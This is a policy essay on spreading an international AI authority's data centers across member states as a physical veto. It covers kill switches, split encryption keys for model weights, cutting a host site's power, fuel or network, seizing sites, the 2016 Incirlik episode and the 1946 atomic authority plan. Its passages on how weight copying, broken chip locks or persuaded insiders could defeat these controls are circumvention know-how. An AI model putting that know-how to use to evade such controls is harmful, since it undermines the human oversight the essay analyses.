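# Spreading an international AI authority's data centers across member states as a physical veto

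## Why members of an international AI authority might want a physical off-switch

An international AI authority would be a body that several states set up to own or run advanced AI systems on their behalf. None exists yet, but researchers have outlined several, mostly modeled on older joint ventures such as CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and Intelsat, which set up the first global network of communications satellites. Some of these designs place the authority's data centers in several member countries. A government hosting a data center could stop the machines there by cutting the power or sending in the police, regardless of the authority's voting rules. Members might want that power as insurance against one another.

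Diplomats have not yet agreed to create an international authority that runs its own AI. In July 2026, 29 countries signed a treaty to found the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, but its declared purpose is cooperation and global governance, as Stan reported in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published that September with 22 signatures, asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain thresholds. Such an institution would oversee AI that others build rather than run its own. The US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed the call by 22 September, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.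 Talks elsewhere are still about principles. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the British prime minister asked nations on 30 November to agree that humans must always keep control of AI.

Europe has come nearest to joint ownership. Seven countries have launched a non-profit laboratory, the European Future AI Lab, which combines public computing time with €800 million of private pledges over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). The lab is due to work on frontier models, the most capable AI models, and should start operating in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. European states also share a network of supercomputers, which Canada is now joining, according to TechSpot's *Europe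 and Canada team up in AI computing alliance that doesn't depend* (2026). Neither venture has the monopoly on frontier AI that the more ambitious proposals would give an international authority.

### What the authority would run on

An AI authority's main physical asset would be its compute, meaning its chips and the data centers that house them. An AI data center contains many specialized processors, usually called GPUs, and the very large electricity supply, cooling and cabling they need. During training, the chips process huge amounts of data and adjust the numbers inside a model, called weights, until it performs well. Once training ends, the weights are in effect a computer file. Running the model, which engineers call inference, means loading the weights onto chips and using them to compute the model's outputs. Anyone with a readable copy of the weights and enough chips can do this.

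An off-switch that cuts the power to a data center interrupts any training under way there, but it does not affect a copy of the model's weights already stored in another country.

The cost of training also explains why states would pool their machines. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), Abecassis, Barry and colleagues argued that training is an enormous fixed cost however many people use the result, whereas inference costs grow with the number of users and are incurred separately in each country. They put the leading training run of 2025 at about half a billion dollars and projected $6.6 billion for 2028, with the cost of the computing cluster behind it rising from $3 billion to more than $20 billion, though they warned that their method has significant limitations. They also counted the AI chips in each country in October 2025, and found the equivalent of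 roughly 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 processors in the US, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other G7 countries combined. An authority that included the US would therefore start with one member owning almost fourteen times as much compute as its main allies combined.

### Why votes might stop counting

International organizations have long had members of unequal power, and weighted votes and treaty articles are usually enough to manage this. Members of an AI authority might want a physical off-switch as well, because very capable AI could upset the balance among them. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, a nonprofit research group that studies the arrival of such systems, makes this argument.

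Forethought defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a system that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. Whoever governs the project that first builds it will by default decide which instructions and values the system follows. If AI then takes over AI research and progress accelerates sharply, a scenario known as an intelligence explosion, the project would soon have systems far more capable than any outside it. It might automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army very fast or disarm other powers without bloodshed. Forethought admits that these examples are speculative. But if anything like them came true, the project would at some point decide what happened next for the world, even if it later chose to hand power back.

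A state that loses a vote usually complies because defiance would damage its trade or alliances or, in the extreme, lead to war. A member that alone possessed the systems just described would no longer face those consequences, and would follow the treaty only as far as it liked. Forethought makes the equivalent point about private firms. Once AGI existed, a chief executive could outwit the board and the largest shareholders or "simply start ignoring their demands".

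Pooling makes this worse in one respect, because it may weaken outside pressure. If a single country ran an AGI project, outside powers could threaten war or withhold chipmaking parts until they got access to the weights. Forethought expects such threats to be somewhat less likely to work against a consortium, which would have more military and economic strength, might contain the whole chip supply chain, and would leave fewer rivals outside. The remaining restraint has to come from inside the consortium. Forethought relies on members to provide it: if one government turns authoritarian, the others can oppose it, provided they have "some meaningful control over the project". A vote gives them little such control if the strongest member can ignore it.

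The case for an off-switch depends on how fast, large and concentrated the jump in AI capability turns out to be. If competitors catch up within months, ordinary diplomacy remains effective and an off-switch adds little. But states would have to sign the treaty before they knew whether that would happen, which is reason enough to consider an off-switch as insurance.

### "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives the most concrete plan for such insurance. The project would have nine founding members. Five are the English-speaking countries that already share intelligence (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are important to making advanced chips. Members could not train a model with more than 10^27 arithmetic operations without the project's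 approval. This rule would give the project its monopoly, but it would also leave a member that joined in good faith without a frontier model of its own if the arrangement failed.

The plan takes its name and much of its structure from Intelsat, the satellite organization. Under Intelsat's interim terms of 1964, the US held 60.1% of the votes but needed some allied votes for important decisions, and it agreed to renegotiate later. It did, and the definitive agreements, in force from 1973, capped the American share at 40% and took management of the system away from COMSAT, the American company that had been running it (Forethought, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, 2025). The AGI plan likewise starts with interim terms, with definitive ones due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. The analogy looks weakest here, because a majority stake in a telephone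 network did not give the US the power to refuse renegotiation with impunity, whereas the strongest member would probably have just gained that power when the AGI talks took place.

In the draft, countries vote in proportion to their equity. The US gets 52% and the other eight founders share 15%. Another 10% goes to countries in good standing, including non-members that agree not to train frontier models, and later entrants can buy the remaining 23%. Most decisions take a simple majority, so the US can make them alone. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the core idea as giving the other countries real influence over a small number of decisions and letting the US "call the shots day to day". Those decisions, which include what values to build into the AI and when to deploy a model or release its weights, require two thirds of the votes and the agreement of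 six of the nine founders.

The draft treaty text in the appendix leaves out the count of founders, which could let the US pass major decisions by itself. Companies can buy equity but get no votes. If they bought the entire 23%, the US would hold 52 of the 77 percentage points that could still carry votes. That is 67.5%, just over the two thirds needed, if only those points are counted. Presumably nobody intended this, but it shows how weak the written protection is, even if every member follows the rules.

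The project's physical provisions are meant to guard against the US breaking the deal. Half of the compute would be in the US and half in other founding states. The data centers would have kill switches, devices that let named parties disable a site, possibly from another country, and the leaders of all founding members would have access to them. Forethought describes the switches as a safeguard in case the US, for instance, seizes all the data centers for itself once AGI exists. Its note does not specify whether one leader could trigger a switch alone. For the switches to serve their purpose, other members would have to be able to use them without US consent, whether alone or together.

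The other founders could also withhold GPUs or the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. The note lists both as threats that might persuade the US to negotiate in the first place. But these threats affect only chips that haven't been made yet. Against a member that already has AGI running in finished data centers, they would take effect late, if at all, while an off-switch would shut down the installed machines immediately.

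Forethought proposes a separate protection for the weights, if technically feasible: encrypting them and splitting the key among the founders so that two thirds must agree to unlock them. A key can be split into shares so that a set number of them can rebuild it but any fewer cannot. With nine founders, the US would need five partners to unlock the weights. Any four founders could block access, but no single founder could.

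Forethought's plan spreads the data centers across countries for reasons unrelated to a host's power to shut them down. Half go to the US because that makes the project more attractive to Washington and because electricity there is generally cheaper and easier to expand. The plan relies on the switches and the encryption for protection, but the draft treaty contains neither. The treaty fixes only the split of the compute, half on American territory and half on that of "a Founding Member country or countries", which would allow the whole second half to be in one place. A government that signed that text could rely only on its control of its own territory.

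### Doubts and a milder version

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the plan, includes a footnote about the switches that reads, "Plausibly, the US wouldn't stand for this." The footnote then describes a more palatable variant, which it credits to the AI researcher Lukas Finnveden. Each founding member would own a specific fraction of all the GPUs and could destroy its own at any time if it thought other countries were breaking the agreement.

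The US would give up less under this variant, since no foreign leader could shut down American chips, but the variant also protects less for the same reason. A member that carries out its threat removes only its own share of the chips and loses its investment, and the others can continue if the remaining chips are enough for their purposes. The variant also gives members the right to destroy the chips they own without specifying where those chips would be. The Netherlands would have the same right to destroy its GPUs in Texas as in Rotterdam, but Dutch officials could physically reach only the ones in Rotterdam.

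The note is work in progress from a line of research that its author does not plan to pursue further, and he calls it "almost certainly off-base in the specifics". He also hesitates about the project as a whole because the regime would be novel, could be bureaucratic and make bad decisions, and would concentrate power more than well-regulated private development. In a footnote, he says he has grown more hesitant since first writing the note. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve the problem of getting AI to do what its developers intend. The first change bears directly on the off-switch, because the fear that a member would escape its treaty obligations is based on sudden jumps in capability.

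### Where other plans would put the machines

The blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues, published from Oxford in November 2025, leaves out the US and China. It addresses "bridge powers", countries with real AI talent and resources but too little scale to keep up alone. It proposes a "semi-distributed" structure with a few core facilities, fewer than the number of participating states, so that enough talented people gather in one place. Some training could run across borders over networked data centers, but concentrated compute would still perform somewhat better. Under this plan, some members would have no core facility on their soil, and which ones would depend on engineering and recruitment.

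The blueprint does treat physical possession as a source of power, but mainly when outsiders have it. It recommends that the partnership minimize its use of compute located in non-member states or owned by foreign entities, because a foreign provider could tamper with the models or cut off access if geopolitical competition intensified. A note adds that this judgment may change if better hardware security makes it much harder for a provider to exploit its physical access. This reasoning applies equally to a member that hosts a core facility and later falls out with its partners, but the blueprint doesn't discuss that case.

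Hosting a data center also doesn't necessarily give a country control over how it is used. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Yi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 775 data center projects outside the US and concluded that building them at home does not guarantee a country digital sovereignty if foreign entities run them. A host that relies on foreign operators can presumably still cut the cable at the fence, but it may not be able to make the machines do what it wants.

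If an international AI authority spreads its data centers among its members, can a host state veto the whole authority's actions, or only shut down the site on its territory? Could the host also keep the machines and use them for itself?

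## What a physical veto is and how a host state could exercise it

Any government can close a building on its own soil. A veto over an international AI authority takes more than that. A host state has a physical veto over a particular operation, such as a training run, if it meets four conditions:

- It has custody of a site that the operation uses, or can take custody at will because its police and soldiers control the ground around the machines.
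- It can stop the site without help from the authority, the company running the building or any other member.
- It can do this before the operation it objects to is complete.
- The stop affects the authority as a whole, which depends on how much of the compute goes down with the site.

No rule has to grant this power, and a rule against using it does not remove it.

The time limit matters because operations differ so much in length that a government can have a physical veto over training a model but not over releasing it. Training a frontier model takes weeks or months, so a host that needs five days to run a site out of fuel can still stop it. Copying the finished model can take minutes. A trillion weights stored at one byte each fill about a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit link can carry in under 15 minutes. A host that first heard about the copying an hour later could not stop it, no matter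 how many soldiers it had at the site.

### Ways to stop the machines without holding the site

A voting veto works only if other people obey it, even when the person casting it is inside the data center. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would halt AI development before it produced systems far smarter than people. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of such systems. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors physically present at the data center, and either could refuse. But if the host government told the operator to start anyway, a foreign inspector could do little more than report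 it.

To exercise a physical veto, a host state has to act, because the machines keep running until someone stops them, and other members will probably notice. With a key veto, like the one over the weights in Forethought's plan, members only have to withhold their shares of a cryptographic key, but this works only if the key is still needed at that point.

Whoever has custody of the building can interfere with Forethought's kill switches. Scher and colleagues looked at a related technology, chip security features that would let other countries remotely govern how the chips are used. They adopted a 2024 estimate that good versions would take two to five years to develop, and in November 2025 they knew of no significant progress since. The estimate also assumes a state that tampers in secret and fears exposure, which would hardly fit a host that had openly seized the site.

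States can also stop a data center by attacking it from outside. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). The strikes interrupted the power and set off fire suppression systems, whose water did further damage. An attack like this can take a site offline as surely as a host can, and it is open to countries that have no custody of the site and never joined the authority. However, the attacker needs weapons that can reach the site and has to violate another state's territory, while the host can usually get the same result by giving an order to a utility company.

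Brookings treats that kind of control as a danger separate from attack. It warns that if much of the American AI industry came to depend on data centers abroad, the host states could gain lasting leverage over US decisions, because the facilities would be so expensive to move. That leverage is a reason for caution in Washington, but it might be the main attraction of hosting for the smaller members of an AI authority.

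### Cutting the power

The most obvious way for a host state to exercise a veto is to cut off a data center's electricity. A grid operator can disconnect a large customer almost immediately and reconnect it later the same day. Thomas notes in *Bypassing the Grid* that Texas passed a law in June 2025 letting its grid operator cut off users drawing more than 75 megawatts when the grid is under stress. The law is meant to prevent blackouts, but it shows that disconnecting a data center can be a routine administrative act. An abrupt cut does little lasting harm to a training run, because developers save copies of a model as it trains and can resume from the last copy, losing only the work done since.

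The operator's defense is backup power, and most data centers have diesel generators to provide it, according to Uptime Institute's *Energy crisis elevates the importance of fuel management* (2026). Diesel capacity at data centers rose from 20 gigawatts in 2018 to 55 gigawatts in 2024, and these generators can run for up to 96 hours on fuel stored at the site (Latitude Media's *The data center boom is a diesel generator boom*). One Amazon data center in Manassas, Virginia, has 93 generators. There is no agreed standard for how long backup should last. In Inside Climate News' *Data Centers’ Use of Diesel Generators for Backup Power Is Commonplace*, an analyst at the research firm BloombergNEF said some business leaders were considering 50 to 100 hours, partly because of the new rules in Texas.

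A grid cutoff on its own may not stop anything for two to four days. That delay is short compared with a three-month training run, but it would matter a great deal if the authority could use it to finish the job or move the work to another country.

### Stopping the fuel

After that, the site needs deliveries. Kelly argued in *Refueling Diesel* that refueling a 500-megawatt data center by truck during an outage is nearly impossible. He works for Enchanted Rock, which sells gas generators and so has a reason to disparage diesel, but the arithmetic supports his claim. A diesel generator gets roughly 14 kilowatt-hours of electricity from a gallon, so a 500-megawatt site would burn more than 800,000 gallons a day, or about a hundred tanker trucks' worth. A host could stop the trucks with a roadblock and let them through whenever it liked. The operator can fill its tanks in advance or shut down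 some of the chips to make the fuel last, but it cannot bring in that many trucks unnoticed.

The bigger change is that developers have begun to build their own power plants, mainly because connecting to the grid takes too long, up to seven years in parts of Virginia. Thomas, who runs Cleanview, a company that tracks power projects, counted 59 American data centers in mid-2026 that planned to generate about 90 gigawatts for themselves, 92% of it announced since the start of 2025. That was more than a quarter of all planned data center capacity in the country. Only about 2 gigawatts was running, mostly at xAI's two Colossus sites near Memphis. By October, the announced total had passed 100 gigawatts, the running capacity had nearly doubled, and the amount under construction had roughly quadrupled, according to *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (Thomas, 2026).

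Some of these sites do not use the grid at all, so cutting off grid power would not affect them. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* reports that a Vantage data center in Virginia has taken all its electricity from its own gas turbines since September 2025. But almost 90% of the world's projects for on-site gas power at data centers were in the US in March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). For now, a site in another country would probably rely on the grid and diesel.

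A site with its own gas plant also depends on a pipeline. Operators can store days' worth of diesel but rarely store much gas, so closing a pipeline might stop a gas-fired site sooner than cutting the grid would stop one with full diesel tanks. Governments can also delay or block gas plants before they open. New Mexico blocked a pipeline that would have supplied a 2.45-gigawatt plant at one of OpenAI and Oracle's Stargate sites, and Thomas expects the project to miss its 2027 target. In New Jersey, the cloud company Nebius has struggled to get an air permit for a 400-megawatt gas plant that most of its planned capacity for Microsoft depends on. Refusing a permit is slow and works best on machines that are not yet running. A host that relied on cutting off fuel would have the most trouble stopping a site with its own nuclear reactor, since one load of fuel lasts a year or more.

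### Water, cables and staff

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. If the cooling fails, they slow down or shut themselves off within minutes to avoid damage. But a host that shuts off the water may not stop the cooling. Some data centers evaporate large amounts of water and would have to cut back once their reserves ran out, perhaps in hours or days. Others circulate the same liquid in a closed loop and release the heat through something like a car radiator, so they could run for a long time without the mains. The operator can choose a closed loop when it designs the site, though this usually takes more electricity. The host can reverse a water cutoff as easily as a grid cutoff, by turning the supply back on.

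Cutting the site's network links would stop some tasks immediately but barely affect others. Users abroad would lose access to any model running at the site, and a training run spread over several countries would lose that site's contribution. But a training run that takes place entirely inside one building, with the data already there, could continue. Operators can also prepare for a cutoff by laying cables along several routes and keeping satellite links in reserve. A satellite link could not replace the connections needed for training across borders, though it might be enough to send instructions or, slowly, a copy of the weights. The host can restore the connection quickly if it switched the cables off at an exchange rather than cutting them.

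Keeping out staff and parts works even more slowly. A government can refuse visas to the authority's engineers, turn them back at the gate or hold spare parts at customs. Parts fail constantly in a cluster of tens of thousands of chips, so the site would deteriorate over days or weeks. The operator can limit the damage by doing much of its work remotely, training local staff and keeping a large store of spares. Once the host relents, only the backlog of repairs remains. This is a weak veto, because a training run might well end before the missing engineers made a difference, but the host could use it to back up a complaint it did not yet want to escalate.

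### Going in

Police can occupy a data center within hours, and guards employed by the authority are unlikely to fight them. Once inside, they can turn the machines off themselves, so the host no longer has to guess how much diesel is in the tanks or which cables the operator has hidden. The operator's best response is to move work to other sites or delete keys before the police arrive. It could also lock the machines so that nobody can use them, but that would stop the machines, which is what a host exercising a veto wants.

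A seizure can be lawful. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US could gather privately owned chips through eminent domain, the government's power to take private property for public purposes with compensation. An international authority might negotiate legal immunity for its premises, which would make seizure illegal but wouldn't physically stop the police. The host can withdraw and hand the building back, but the other members may no longer trust the machines in it and would have to check whether anyone had altered or copied anything.

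Destroying the chips is the only measure that a host cannot reverse. The host can do it as soon as its people are inside, and the operator's only defense is to have enough chips elsewhere. Finnveden's proposal, in which each founder could destroy its own GPUs, relies on this measure. The treaty by Scher and colleagues would prohibit destroying chips without inspectors' supervision, and would count even broken chips as working until its technical body had certified their destruction. Such a rule makes sense because if a host announced that it had destroyed 50,000 chips and let nobody in to check, its partners would have to consider that it might have kept them.

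All these measures work only if a government can physically reach the machines. In *Escape velocity*, the policy writer Leicht points out that the usual responses to runaway AI, such as sending in troops or shutting down power stations, would not work on data centers in orbit. He thinks much of the new computing capacity of the 2030s might go there if launches become cheap enough. A member could still block a ground station on its territory, but it could not reach the machines themselves.

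### Incirlik, July 2016

No host state has yet shut down an international AI authority's data center, but Turkey once disrupted an American air operation in a similar way. In July 2016, the US and its allies were flying missions against the Islamic State group from Incirlik Air Base in southern Turkey, which Turkey owned and operated. On the night of 15 July, part of the Turkish military attempted a coup. Turkish authorities cut commercial power to the base at about 7:30 the next morning and had closed the airspace around it by 10:30, Stars and Stripes (2016) reported.

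Some officials said that Turkey closed the airspace to ground any pilots still loyal to the plotters. Some analysts suspected that it also wanted leverage over the US, because President Erdoğan was asking the US that same day to extradite Fethullah Gülen, the cleric he blamed for the coup, and the closure had stranded an American air wing. The flights resumed at about 2:30 p.m. on 17 July, after Turkey had reopened the airspace. By then the base's Turkish commander was in custody, accused of taking part in the coup.

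The power stayed off until 22 July, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Power restored at Incirlik Air Base*, so coalition aircraft flew for five days from a base with no grid electricity. Generators had also been running while the planes were grounded. The power cut made life at the base uncomfortable, but it was the closed airspace that stopped the missions.

The base had too little reserve fuel for its generators to power all of it, so commanders had to choose which areas got electricity, and some airmen slept on cots at their workplaces (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Incirlik Ran Low on Reserves During Power Outage*). A C-5M transport plane brought in about 5,500 gallons of fuel, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service. More than 50 extra airmen came from other bases to keep repairs on schedule (Sanders 2016, *USAFE Airmen integrate, coordinate continuing 39th ABW missions*).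 Turkey could have made all of this much harder. Power Magazine's *Turmoil in Turkey Cuts Power to U.S. Military Base* pointed out during the outage that flying in generator fuel indefinitely would be complicated. With the airspace closed, it would have been impossible. A 500-megawatt data center needs far more power than the base and would burn the C-5M's load in about nine minutes.

Control of the airspace above the runway was effective because the Americans had no substitute for it, whereas they did have one for Turkish electricity. Cutting the grid connection would likewise not quickly stop a data center with full diesel tanks. If the host has a week, it can block fuel deliveries. If it has only an afternoon, it probably has to send people into the building, because the operator cannot replace the site however well it prepares.

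Turkey controlled the site, acted alone and was quick enough to stop flights from Incirlik, but it did not have a physical veto over the campaign because the coalition could use other bases. The coalition sent up more refueling aircraft so that planes from farther away could reach northern Iraq and Syria, as it had done before Turkey first let it use Incirlik for strikes in 2015. A military spokesman called the effect on the ground "exceedingly minimal" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Power Back at Incirlik, Life Returns to Normal*, but he had an interest in playing it down, and the closure lasted little more than a day. Stars and Stripes noted that an estimated third of all aerial refueling flew out of Incirlik and that losing the base for long could force the coalition to reorganize. Still, a host state that wants a veto has to consider whether the authority could shift its computing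 to data centers elsewhere.

### A treaty that wants few sites

The number of other sites depends partly on treaty design, and one published draft is designed to keep that number low. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Scher and colleagues' treaty is a revised version of this draft. The draft would create an international agency to prevent such AI, so the agency would police other people's chips rather than run its own.

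Under the draft, any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility declared to the agency. Governments would have 120 days to gather their chips into these facilities and submit a register of locations, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. They would have to keep the number of facilities low enough for the agency to monitor them all, and consolidate further if it asked. The draft's annotations suggest that intelligence services could probably find an undeclared data center with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents.

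The main purpose of using a few big sites is monitoring, but the annotations add that such sites are also easier to shut down or destroy if a government breaks the treaty. Their example is Iran, which agreed in its 2015 nuclear deal to keep its working uranium centrifuges at two sites, Natanz and Fordow. Israel and the US struck both in June 2025. The revised version drops this example and has other countries "disable" a persistent violator's chips, where the earlier notes had "destroy". It keeps the argument that a government has less reason to start a secret AI project if it expects that others could stop it.

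This plan is meant for an attack from outside, with the host as the likely target. But the same concentration would help a host that wanted to act against an authority running its own AI. If the host had two large sites on its territory instead of forty small ones, it would know where to send the police and could shut both down on the same morning. An authority could concentrate its chips within each country and still spread them among countries, for example by giving nine members one very large site each. But a foreign air force would also know where to strike, and destroying a member's only site would destroy that member's physical veto along with the chips.

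## The atomic precedent: spreading plants for balance, not for a veto

Forethought's draft treaty would specify how much of the compute is in the US and how much is elsewhere. The idea of specifying locations in a charter goes back to the first serious plan for controlling atomic energy. In March 1946, five consultants to a State Department committee chaired by Dean Acheson proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency, led the group, and its plan became known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. The Authority would have run the dangerous atomic plants itself and placed them in several countries. The consultants wanted to ensure that no country would gain by seizing the plants, not to give each host a way to shut the Authority down.

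### The consultants' argument

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* starts from ownership by an international Authority, which would mine all the world's uranium and thorium, run the reactors and separation plants that turned them into bomb material, and hold the stockpiles. Governments and companies could have small research reactors and other equipment that its consultants considered safe. A national uranium mine would be illegal whatever its purpose, so nobody would have to work out a government's intentions before raising the alarm.

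The consultants then considered how this could fail. The UN or the Authority might collapse, or a government might suddenly seize the plants on its soil. In 1946 the important sites, Hanford, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, were all in the US, so other countries had to trust American intentions or start secret bomb programs of their own. The consultants thought international guards could be "little more than a token", because the Authority could not defend a plant against the army of the country around it.

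Protection therefore had to come from similar plants in other countries. If one government seized its plants, the others would have equivalent ones within their own borders, and "the act of seizure need not place them at a disadvantage". The consultants called this a strategic balance and expected the charter to need a systematic plan for it. Security would determine which countries got the dangerous plants, and each host could then choose the site that best suited its economy.

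A seizure would also take time to produce a military advantage. The consultants wanted the Authority to keep its stockpiles small and to store material diluted or "denatured", meaning mixed with other isotopes so that it could not go straight into a bomb. They estimated that a government would need a year or more after a seizure to make enough weapons to affect the outcome of a war. Everyone else would know about the seizure from the first day and could use that time to prepare. In its chapter on the transition, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* says the US could respond by taking over the plants on its own territory and getting ready for atomic war. If the system broke down, the host countries would enter an arms race from roughly equal positions.

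Some of these premises were already in doubt. Two months earlier, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff had approved a paper, *Guidance as to the Military Implications of a United Nations Commission*. They thought a country could turn peaceful atomic material into weapons fairly quickly, easily and secretly. The consultants relied on denaturing to reduce this danger, but it works much better for uranium, which a country would have to enrich again, than for plutonium, which can make a bomb in almost any isotopic mix. The consultants also believed that nobody could hide a whole program from mine to bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the American program, said that August that it would not be difficult to hide any of the Oak Ridge processes inside a large industrial plant. A hidden plant would give a country more than its share, even if the Authority had distributed its own plants evenly.

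The balance also protected only countries that had plants. The Joint Chiefs estimated that a great power starting from scratch would need five to seven years to make atomic explosives with help on specialized equipment, and fifteen to twenty without it. A country that already hosted plants might need only one year. A country without plants would have to rely on the other hosts to restrain one that broke the agreement.

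The US already had its plants, but other host countries would have had to wait for the Authority to build theirs, so for some years the US would have been the only host that mattered. Groves thought the whole transition would take at least five years. The consultants presented this to American readers as an advantage, in a passage that other governments could also read. If the plan broke down at any point, they wrote, "we shall be in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons." An AI authority that began with American data centers and added foreign ones later would face the same problem, and it might be worse if the most important advances in AI came before the foreign sites opened.

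### Why a balance is not a veto

A strategic balance works if the other members can carry on after one of them seizes its site, while a physical veto works if they cannot. Suppose nine members each host a ninth of an authority's compute. If eight sites are enough for the authority's work, a host that seizes its own gains little over the others and cannot stop them. If the work needs all nine, any host can stop it. Spare capacity strengthens the balance and weakens the veto, so a charter that calls for "dispersed" data centers without specifying the spare capacity could produce either.

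The two arrangements also guard against different dangers. The consultants worried mainly that a host government might turn on its neighbors. Members of an AI authority might worry just as much about the authority itself, particularly if its strongest member had gained control of it. To keep the atomic Authority in check, the consultants proposed that some UN body, perhaps the Security Council, supervise it much as congressional committees and the Bureau of the Budget supervised American agencies. They did not suggest that a host should close its plants if the supervision failed.

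A host that closed a plant would also have lost a source of energy. The production reactors would have given off large amounts of heat, and the consultants expected the Authority to supply the host with electricity or steam from them. A data center uses the host's electricity, so a government that shut one down would lose taxes and jobs but free up power for other customers.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* breaks making bombs into three stages: obtaining raw materials, producing plutonium or uranium-235, and turning these into weapons. If the Authority had put all the mines in one country, all the reactors in a second and the weapons laboratory in a third, each of the three governments would have had a physical veto, because it could have stopped the work by closing its part. The consultants instead wanted similar plants in several countries, which would have made each plant replaceable.

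An American general soon raised an idea much closer to a veto. On 22 August 1946, the US delegation to the UN Atomic Energy Commission met its military advisers in New York. According to the Department of State's *Notes of a Meeting* (1946), General Cabell suggested distributing the components of atomic bombs among several powers so that no country could use the bombs alone. The Security Council would call in the parts if it needed a bomb.

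The notes record two main objections. The first, "Big Power veto", probably meant that any of the Council's five permanent members could block the vote to call in the parts. A power holding an essential component could also have refused to send it, whatever the Council decided. The second objection was that assembling the bombs would take too long for weapons meant for instant use, even if the Council could act by simple majority. Similarly, requiring every host's cooperation might be tolerable for an AI authority's three-month training run, but it would be much harder to accept when the authority was running a model to fend off a cyberattack.

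### Which premises hold for data centers

The premise about guards applies almost unchanged to data centers, since an authority's guards could not keep the host country's police out of those either.

The premise about similar sites applies less well to AI, partly because model weights can be copied. A government that seized the plutonium at its site would get only that site's share of the stockpile. But a site that runs an AI model normally has a complete copy of the weights, perhaps in encrypted form, so the host of the smallest site could obtain the same model as the host of the largest. The other hosts would still have their own copies, so the theft alone would not put them behind. They would fall behind if they had far fewer chips to run the model on.

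An equal division of the authority's chips would not settle that, because members would also have chips of their own. The 1946 plan avoided this problem by making national production plants illegal. Forethought's AI plan restricts only very large training runs, so members could keep their private data centers. Suppose an authority put the equivalent of 100,000 H100 processors in each of the G7 countries and then broke up, with each host keeping the chips on its soil. On the October 2025 counts by Abecassis and colleagues, the US would have about 1.18 million in all, and the other six countries about 680,000 between them. The chips in each country have multiplied since, but an even spread of the authority's machines can still leave a very uneven balance among its members. A charter aimed at balance would have to count national chips too, or give the strongest member a smaller share of the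 joint ones, and the US would probably resist both.

The year of warning does not carry over to data centers. A government that seized an atomic plant still had to run it, extract the material and build the bombs. A data center that already has readable weights, software and cooperative staff can do useful work for its new owner the same day. The authority could try to restore the delay by locking the chips or encrypting the weights, which might leave a host with machines it could not use, like the Soviet warheads Ukraine inherited in 1991. The consultants' plan to denature their material was similar, but most of their year came from industrial work that no government could skip, whereas a lock delays a host only until someone breaks it or persuades an insider to open it.

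Losing that year does not necessarily destroy the balance, since the other hosts could start using their own machines just as quickly if they had working access. A lock that stops everyone equally gives nobody an advantage, but if only the seizing government can get around it, the other hosts' similar sites are of little use to them. Governments would also have to decide how to respond to a seizure within days, rather than the year the consultants had given them. That might be too little time for a cabinet to agree on anything, especially if the seizing host claimed that it was only carrying out a safety inspection.

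The consultants attached great importance to danger signals that were "clear, simple, and vivid". Soldiers at the gate of a data center would be such a signal. But a host that wanted only the model could try to copy the weights without occupying the building. An auditor who finds plutonium missing from a vault knows that something is wrong, but copying leaves the original weights in place, so an auditor who finds every file there could still have missed a theft.

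The 1946 argument therefore applies to AI only in a limited case. Spreading the data centers gives some protection against a host that openly seizes a locked site, if the other members can unlock theirs and no member has a large private stock of chips. It gives very little protection against a country like the US, which could add the authority's machines to a far larger number of its own.

### What became of the siting clause

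Bernard Baruch, a financier who led the American delegation, presented a version of the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission in June 1946. A UN index to the commission's papers lists "protection and strategic location of premises and property" under the American proposal, so the subject reached the commission.

The Americans had not agreed on who would choose the locations. At the August meeting, Ferdinand Eberstadt, one of Baruch's advisers, thought that the Authority could not have unlimited power over where plants went. He suggested that it might have to get approval from the UN's Military Staff Committee, made up of the military chiefs of the Security Council's five permanent members or their representatives. General Kenney thought the committee should at least make recommendations. Groves wanted it to rule on the location of individual large plants but not of every installation.

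This would have given the great powers considerable influence over where the plants went. When the group discussed having the same committee help certify each stage of the transition, Kenney saw an advantage in "retaining the veto", since the committee reports to the Security Council. If the veto had also applied to siting, a permanent member might have been able to block a plant in a rival's territory, and the balance would have depended on the consent of the governments it was supposed to restrain.

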